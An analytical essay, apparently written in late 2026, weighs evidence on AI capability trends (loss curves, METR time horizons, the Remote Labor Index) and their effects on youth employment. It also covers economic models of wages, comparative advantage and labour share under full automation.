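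The figure of seven is uncertain. METR's range is about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is so large partly because its denominator, the earlier decline, is close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Such a small denominator also makes the ratio very sensitive to small errors.

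The way progress was measured may also explain some of the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the fragments a model predicts, and the published graph may not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so without a correction the graph could hide progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with later progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement method produced the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

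If the break is real, it could still have a fairly ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, loss fell steeply because delayed improvements arrived all at once, and it should level off once they run out. This explanation fits the flat years well. Anthropic's record gives it some support, because the company's loss kept falling before 2026 and its recent acceleration is less clear. However, the two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

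Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that record in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a response to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if used this way. The last two objections are about using loss as a limit, but the first also applies to using it as a measure of progress, because loss reflects only pretraining and not what a model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same loss, but their ECI scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

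Loss can therefore stay flat while abilities rise quickly. The opposite may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. In a research note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly moves. One hypothesis is that OpenAI's progress shifted between pretraining and the use of extra output, so its models' overall abilities grew at a steadier rate. For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has recently improved much faster, but weak evidence that its models' overall abilities have.

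### Tasks that need judgment

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

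These results show a large gap in ability, but they don't show that progress has stalled. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade the result, so one would expect slower progress on judgment, though how much slower is unknown.

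The distinction matters most for research. A program can often check the result of an experiment, but it may take months to learn whether it was the right experiment to run. AI could therefore become superhuman at running experiments while still needing people to choose them.

### Success on real work

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do less well on these tasks than on METR's original tasks.

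Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. Using these data and similar figures from Google, he estimated 80% time horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the same models' ECI scores gave horizons of about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as his estimates. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either projection.

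This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of assignment an employer can safely give to AI. The size of the gap depends on the success rate, though. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on real work is probably between two and three hours. METR's working week, about 40 hours, is 13 to 20 times as long, which is a smaller gap than Naam's but still very large.

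An 80% success requirement is also hard to meet when some tasks are impossible, for example because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies.

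Naam's conclusion about speed is less secure, because it rests on a few months of data at one success rate. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest faster growth. Under the logistic curve with *β* equal to 1, a rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the original seven. A flatter curve would imply even faster growth. The calculation is rough because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would inflate the improvement, or started giving them harder ones, which would hide some of it.

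Evidence from outside the big AI companies also shows a gap between test scores and useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. However, success rates on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, have risen steeply since 2025.

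## How much human work has AI taken over so far?

AI's abilities, its use, and its effects on jobs and output need separate measures, because AI may be able to do a task that nobody uses it for, and people may use it without anyone losing a job. Over the past year AI has become much better at paid work, and its use has spread. Its effect on jobs still looks small and falls mainly on young people, and national output shows no clear effect.

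### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do whole pieces of paid work. The researchers bought past projects from experienced freelancers, along with the instructions and files needed to do them. The 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

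An AI agent receives the instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as meeting the brief equally well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the AI deliverables, missing pieces in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The projects Manus succeeded on were cheaper than average, making up only 1.2% of the total value.

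The rate rose slowly at first. It was still below 5% six months after the launch, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. By July 2026 it had reached 16%, The Decoder reported. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and 17.9% to 21.3% for the other models it listed, so the latest jump comes from a single model.

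The index rises steeply partly because each project either passes or fails. If many projects are slightly too hard for AI, a modest improvement lets many of them pass at once. The odds of passing (passes divided by failures) are less sensitive to this. They rose about sevenfold in the eight months to July and almost fourfold in the next four months, or about 28% a month and then 39% a month. Progress probably did speed up, but by much less than the index's percentages suggest.

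A score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with clients, working in a team or waiting to see results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole profession. A client would also have to work out which results are good enough. The evaluators took only about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare each result with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. Still, 100% is probably above the human level, because a second freelancer with the same brief would not always match the first.

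### What people use AI for

Many Americans use AI at work, but fewer use it in place of another person. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a US survey in which 46% of adults said they used language models at work by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

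That survey comes close to measuring replacement directly, but it counts people rather than hours, so someone who no longer asks a colleague to proofread one report a month counts the same as someone who has stopped hiring a designer.

The Anthropic Economic Index shows how people use one company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations. Claude then classifies the conversations by whether the user is handing over the task (automation) or getting help with it (assistance). For example, asking for a finished contract would be automation, while asking for criticism of a draft would be assistance.

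Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, August revision) grouped occupations by the share of their related Claude conversations that automated tasks. Occupations in the highest group each accounted for 0.73% of Claude conversations on average, compared with 0.05% in the lowest. Heavy use and automation therefore tend to go together, though automating a task does not necessarily replace a worker.

Businesses were still cautious about AI in January 2026. Firms told the Federal Reserve's regional banks that they were exploring it mainly to raise productivity, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Fed officials described its current effect on employment as limited, although one IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. These are anecdotes from selected firms, and AI companies use the technology much more heavily.

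Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to using AI. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Companies are also building for much greater use. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. This investment reflects the sales companies expect, but customers may take longer to find uses for AI.

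### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment is the *Canaries* study, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do. They then compared how employment had changed in each group, and at each age, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

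Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed groups at the start, there were about 89 at the end. There would have been about 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the other three groups, so the shortfall is 21 out of 110, or about 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

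Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Workers of all ages became less likely to leave their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. The state now tracks such job losses through unemployment-insurance claims with the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, a dashboard built by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026).

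Young workers may suffer most because beginners rely on what they learned from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned. Experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. Data on how people use AI support this explanation. In occupations where people use Claude more for automation, employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation of automation. This link weakens steadily with age. Where people use Claude more for assistance, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

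Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused. One difficulty is that demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. But AI is good at much of what colleges teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect.

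The sample is also unrepresentative, because the ADP clients in it are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. AI has probably contributed to the gap but could easily account for only half of it.

### Weak hiring without mass layoffs

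Studies of the whole labour market often find no effect from AI, despite the 19% gap. On October 14, 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. The lab's first analysis, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), had found the mix changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before AI was widespread.

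Most of the difference arises because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A loss of 21 potential jobs for every 100 among young workers in those groups therefore comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job losses as their first finding.

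Jobs that employers never offer are also hard to count. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited it with a promotion. Someone who was never hired could not have reported losing a job. They may not count as unemployed either, because official statistics include only people looking for work. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force.

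Some of the studies conflict. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find jobs. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. Its national survey may include too few graduates to reveal a moderate effect, but it is good evidence against a very large one.

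The effect might extend beyond the youngest workers. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US covered by Axios (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the ADP data, the problem was a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. However, the 1.5 million figure assumes the old trend would have continued, and the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised around AI.

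Official figures show the same combination of little hiring and few layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 employers hired workers equal to 3.4% of payrolls and laid off 1%. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000, but unemployment was only 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Hourly pay grew by 3.0% over the year, while inflation was near 4%. A loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish from no change. The three-month average is more informative, and *A weakening labor market* (Gould) puts it at 47,000 new jobs a month. The same article says unemployment fell slightly in November because people left the labour force.

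Economists at Goldman Sachs think the layoffs are delayed. They expect one more year of low hiring and few layoffs, followed by a larger effect from AI. They cite the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, which fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Employers may likewise wait for a downturn before they cut jobs that AI can do. One Goldman economist estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition.

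The history makes this plausible, but nobody can test it until a recession comes. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would also predict a quiet labour market. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich whose filling shrinks and whose bun grows as people spend less time on the core task and more on checking and supervising.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

AI can't fully explain the slowdown in hiring, because hiring has also slowed for people whose work it hardly affects. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

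Higher interest rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, which probably explains some of the general slowdown but not the gap among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked.

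Many firms hired heavily during the pandemic and later had more staff than they needed, which could explain much of the white-collar decline that began in 2023. It explains the young workers' gap less well, because exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022 and then fell below it.

An ageing population and lower immigration also reduce the number of new jobs the economy needs to keep unemployment steady, which helps explain how job growth could nearly stop while unemployment fell. Separately, Kaymak has found that since about 2000, young college graduates have been losing their advantage over high-school graduates in finding work, according to Business Journal Daily.

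A general hiring freeze might produce the *Canaries* pattern without AI. A freeze barely affects people who already have jobs, but it does affect people leaving college, and occupations exposed to AI recruit more of their staff from college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked jobs that don't require a degree and workers aged 18 to 21. They found a similar gap in both cases, which is evidence that a freeze doesn't fully explain the pattern.

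### Twelve signs of an economic transformation

If machines were taking over a large part of human work, output should eventually grow faster. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which growth keeps accelerating because of improvements in computing and AI. He proposed six tests:

- capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour
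- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital is rising relative to output
- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- productivity gains that official accounts miss are rising

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Transformation Tracker, updates his tests with twelve indicators. It keeps his tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of computers and software. The lab dropped two others because nobody measures them regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio might rise while firms build data centres and then fall once automated factories produce far more with the same equipment.

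To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data from around 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many possible histories after 2019 in which the indicator stays near its 2010 trend level, apart from its usual ups and downs. If the latest one-year average is higher than at least 95% of the simulations, the lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. From the 80th to the 95th percentile it counts as mild evidence, and at the 20th or below as contradictory evidence. These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

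| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of total factor productivity; growth of output per hour; energy consumption; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
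| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is output growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. The last two neutral indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital across its whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making more machines with no human labour. Interest rates are on the list because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, so borrowers would have to pay them higher interest.

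The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, and even that assessment may overstate the evidence. The simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so an indicator that only continues an older upward trend can earn a strong rating. Both indicators rated strong fit this pattern, and they began rising long before ChatGPT. Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve indicators in the mild or strong categories. Six are in those categories, but three of them measure investment in computers, software and research, so they are not independent signs.

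Growth in output and in the two measures of productivity would show extra production most directly, and all three indicators are neutral. Official statistics miss some of the AI boom, however. Epoch AI estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country. Unrecorded investment in reorganising work, which the productivity J-curve describes, may hide more growth. A correction of 0.3 points would matter in an ordinary year but is tiny compared with growth of 30% a year.

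### Is automation in the economy accelerating?

The *Canaries* data allow a rough test because they track the same measure over time. Young workers in exposed occupations fell 15% behind in the 32 months to July 2025, about 0.47 points a month. The gap grew by another four points in the next 11 months, about 0.36 a month. Fortune (2026) puts the recent pace on the study's online dashboard at roughly half a point a month. On either figure, the gap has widened at a fairly steady rate while AI was improving faster than before.

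AI ability has accelerated, but there is no good evidence yet that automation in the economy has. AI use could be accelerating without showing up in jobs or output. Survey questions about AI use differ from year to year, so the results can't show whether use is accelerating.

The economic data also predate the best AI models. The ADP records end in June 2026 and the tracker's ratings date from July 1, when the top score on the Remote Labor Index was at most about 16%. No employment study yet covers a full quarter in which firms could use a model that scores 41%. Firms can buy access to a new model in an afternoon, but as with earlier technologies, many will have to reorganise before they gain much from AI.

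If automation accelerated, the first signs would probably appear among workers. The gap might start to grow by a full point a month or spread to people in their thirties, or layoffs in exposed occupations might rise without a recession. Productivity growth would be more convincing evidence that machines were doing much more of the work, but it would probably come later.

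## What changes if machines can do every kind of work?

Like earlier machines, AI has so far left some tasks to people. Full automation would be different in kind, because machines could do every task.

### Why general automation is different

Someone who loses a job to a narrow machine can move to work that the machine can't do. When dial telephones replaced operators, young women became typists and waitresses. A general machine could also type and serve tables, so a displaced worker would face competition from it in every other job. She might still find work, but only at a wage low enough to compete with the cost of the machine.

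New kinds of work would protect workers less than before. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that new jobs mostly recombine things people could already do. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what result is wanted from an AI model, writing a request, reading the output and judging whether to try again. A machine that already had all these abilities could do the job as soon as the job was created. In the past, people had new work to themselves for years or decades while engineers developed machines for it.

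General automation can also reach many occupations at once. A better loom affected weavers, but paralegals, translators and accountants can all use the same AI model, so an improvement to it reaches all three on the day it is released. People leaving one occupation might then find that employers in the others are also cutting back. Physical work would probably change more slowly, since someone has to build each robot.

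Finally, labour becomes something companies can manufacture. If demand for accountants rises today, their pay rises too, because training more takes years. With general AI, a company could meet that demand by buying more chips and running more copies of a program. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call this "artificial labour". It does the work of a person, but investors can own it and pay for more of it, as they do with machinery. They define "breakaway" as the point when savings from the income of machines and artificial labour can pay for further automation, without any savings from wages.

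*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models partial automation with three groups of workers. Wages fall for workers whom AI can replace as AI gets cheaper. Wages rise in line with national output for workers such as nurses, whom AI helps but can't replace, and rise faster still for people who build AI. Under full automation, however, everyone belongs to the first group, including the people who build AI.

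### What caps the wage

Suppose an office worker earns $25 an hour, and a machine needs $40 of compute to do an hour of her work. Her employer has no reason to replace her. If the cost falls to $4, no employer who can use the machine will pay her more than $4 an hour for that work, and if it falls to $0.40, none will pay her more than $0.40.

When machines can do only some kinds of work, a worker can escape the limit they place on her wage by changing jobs. Once machines can do every task, her wage can't stay above the price of a machine for whichever of her tasks is most expensive to automate. If a machine costs $0.40 an hour to write reports and $15 an hour to repair boilers, someone who can do both could earn up to $15 an hour.

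A lower dollar wage doesn't have to mean a lower standard of living, because cheap machine work also makes goods cheaper. Suppose a worker's hourly wage equals the price of an hour of the same work done by machine, and a meal takes half an hour of work plus $2 of land and energy.

| Machine price of an hour's work | Price of a meal | Meals an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $22 | 1.8 |
| $4 | $4 | 1.0 |
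| $0.40 | $2.20 | 0.18 |

The worker gets poorer because land and energy don't get cheaper along with labour. If meals required only labour, an hour's wage would buy two meals in every row. Technology for growing food with less land would help her, but data centres would hurt her if they bid up the price of land and energy.

### Does the difficulty of work have an upper limit?

Korinek and Suh examine how wages would change on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as how much compute a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

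As the threshold rises, the productivity effect pushes wages up, while displacement pushes them down by crowding people into the tasks that remain. Labour stops being scarce, and its pay falls to that of an equivalent amount of capital, once

*K*/*L* ≤ *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. The units are chosen so that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

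With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or 91%. In an example with that ratio and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. Wages can collapse well before full automation because, although the remaining 9% of tasks still require people, there are more than enough people to do them.

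Investment has the opposite effect, because more capital makes labour scarce again. The outcome depends on whether automation or investment is faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all of which start with machines able to do about 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | Is there an upper limit on complexity? | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
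| Baseline AGI | Yes | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Yes | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | No | Fast at first, then slow | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Even if there is no upper limit on how difficult tasks can be, wages collapse if difficult tasks are too rare, because automation then outpaces investment. Scarce natural resources also hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about ten years. But if machines also automate research, better technology can make wages rise again after a collapse.

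The main argument for an upper limit on the complexity of tasks people can do is that human brains have finite computing power. I find no comparable argument for unlimited complexity, except that law or custom may reserve some tasks for people permanently.

Even so, we can't infer dates from a limit. The model's 20-year and 5-year figures are assumptions taken from a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The model also treats compute as the only obstacle, although gaps in training data may hold AI back for longer on some tasks.

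### Bottleneck work and accessory work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the assumption that AI can do all work and that compute keeps growing, and asks what people would still do. The answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science are likely examples. Other work is accessory, meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Examples might include crafts, hospitality and customer support. ("Accessory" is the term in Restrepo's July 2025 draft, and the October version uses "supplementary".)

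Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If a bottleneck task were left entirely to people, it would become more and more valuable as everything else grew, until it was worth using compute to do it. People may keep some accessory work to themselves, but employers would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

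Once machines do all the bottleneck work, labour and compute no longer multiply each other's value. They simply add up. In the simplest case,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Workers receive *A* × *H*, so the labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If compute equals human work, workers get 50% of income. If there is nine times as much compute, they get 10%, and at 99 times they get 1%. Their total pay is the same in all three cases, but everything else has grown.

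Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which comes to at most about 10^28 for eight billion people. One estimate of the compute civilisation could eventually build is 10^54. This estimate is very speculative, but even if it were a trillion times too high, the labour share would still be negligible.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle leave and recreate the old economy among themselves, so in an efficient market they must earn, as a group, at least as much as they would there. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute and produces everything with labour. Korinek and Suh start with an economy where machines already do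 many tasks and labour is scarce, which makes wages high. In their basic model, full automation returns wages to the level they would have with no automation. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't guarantee that today's workers would keep their current pay.

The proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers who left the AI economy would still compete with it for land and energy. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply.

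How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, a discovery can automate the last task in someone's line of work, and their wage drops at once.

### Comparative advantage, with numbers

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by doing it, even if they are worse at it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) uses this principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything.

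In Smith's example, a unit of compute can run an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could instead do $2,000 of electrical engineering. If there is only one unit, it should do the engineering, which leaves the patient for the human doctor to see. Together, the AI and the doctor then produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor has nothing else useful to do.

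Now suppose companies can build as much compute as they like for $50 a unit. They add AI engineers until more engineering is no longer worth the cost, and they also run AI doctors. An AI appointment now costs $50. A human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so patients will pay the human doctor at most $10. If compute falls to $1 a unit, they will pay at most 20 cents. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but that only determines who should do which work, not whether the pay covers food and rent.

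Smith replies that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, which would keep compute expensive. That is right as long as supply can't keep up with demand, and chip factories are becoming more expensive to build. But if companies can always build another unit of compute for $50, competition will push its price towards $50, however valuable its best use is. In a 2026 introduction to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that good jobs are possible rather than certain. They depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on data centres.

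Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could fall too low to live on. When people are the only workers, starvation wages eventually reduce the number of workers, which pushes wages back up. AI systems need only energy and hardware, so they could keep working at wages on which no person could survive. The essay predicts that new technology will raise wages for some time, perhaps many years, but that scarce land and energy will push them down once innovation slows. The mechanism is sound, but the essay's probabilities of wages falling below subsistence, 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, are one writer's guesses.

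### Are people like horses?

The decline of horses is a good argument against the view that comparative advantage guarantees plenty of jobs at decent pay. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, those resources were worth more elsewhere. People still keep horses for recreation, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, but there are far fewer horses than before.

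The comparison with horses is a poor guide to what would happen to people themselves. Horses had no income of their own, and their owners stopped breeding them when they were no longer profitable. People own property, vote, and can support relatives who don't work. They are also customers, and may prefer to buy some things from one another. A person whose labour is worth 20 cents an hour could still live well on other income.

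### Work that people want people to do

Some work may keep its value because a person does it. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs that play much better. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could, in principle, keep the labour share high. Suppose satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* is

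*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*).

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. But the supply of human services is fixed at one unit, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that an extra one is worth almost nothing. With one unit of machine-made goods, human services account for 9% of spending. Their share rises to 52% with five units and 99% with ten.

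Forethought nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. The formula treats machine-made goods as a fixed set of products that people eventually tire of, but companies keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, largely because companies introduced many alternatives. Human services also take up customers' time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up other entertainment, and machines might make that entertainment far better.

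*What will be scarce?* is more optimistic. It predicts that richer customers will spend more on a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, though it accepts that the overall labour share may fall. In one experiment it describes, an artwork's value rose by 44% when it was the only copy if a human had made it, and by 21% if AI had. It also notes that Starbucks began hiring more baristas after deciding that cutting staff and automating had been a mistake.

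Such preferences may not lead to much pay. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers who thought it was by an AI rated it lower, but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Nursing and teaching also differ from art, because patients mainly want to get well and pupils mainly want to learn. If machines did both jobs better than people, the demand for human nurses and teachers would depend on how much people valued human company for its own sake. That might support many jobs, but probably not most of the jobs that exist now.

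### Jobs that only a person may do

Governments could also require a human for some work. Korinek and Suh call jobs that machines could do but society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", such as judge, lawmaker and priest. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising, but if there were only a few, everyone else would compete for them and pay would stay high only for the people who got one.

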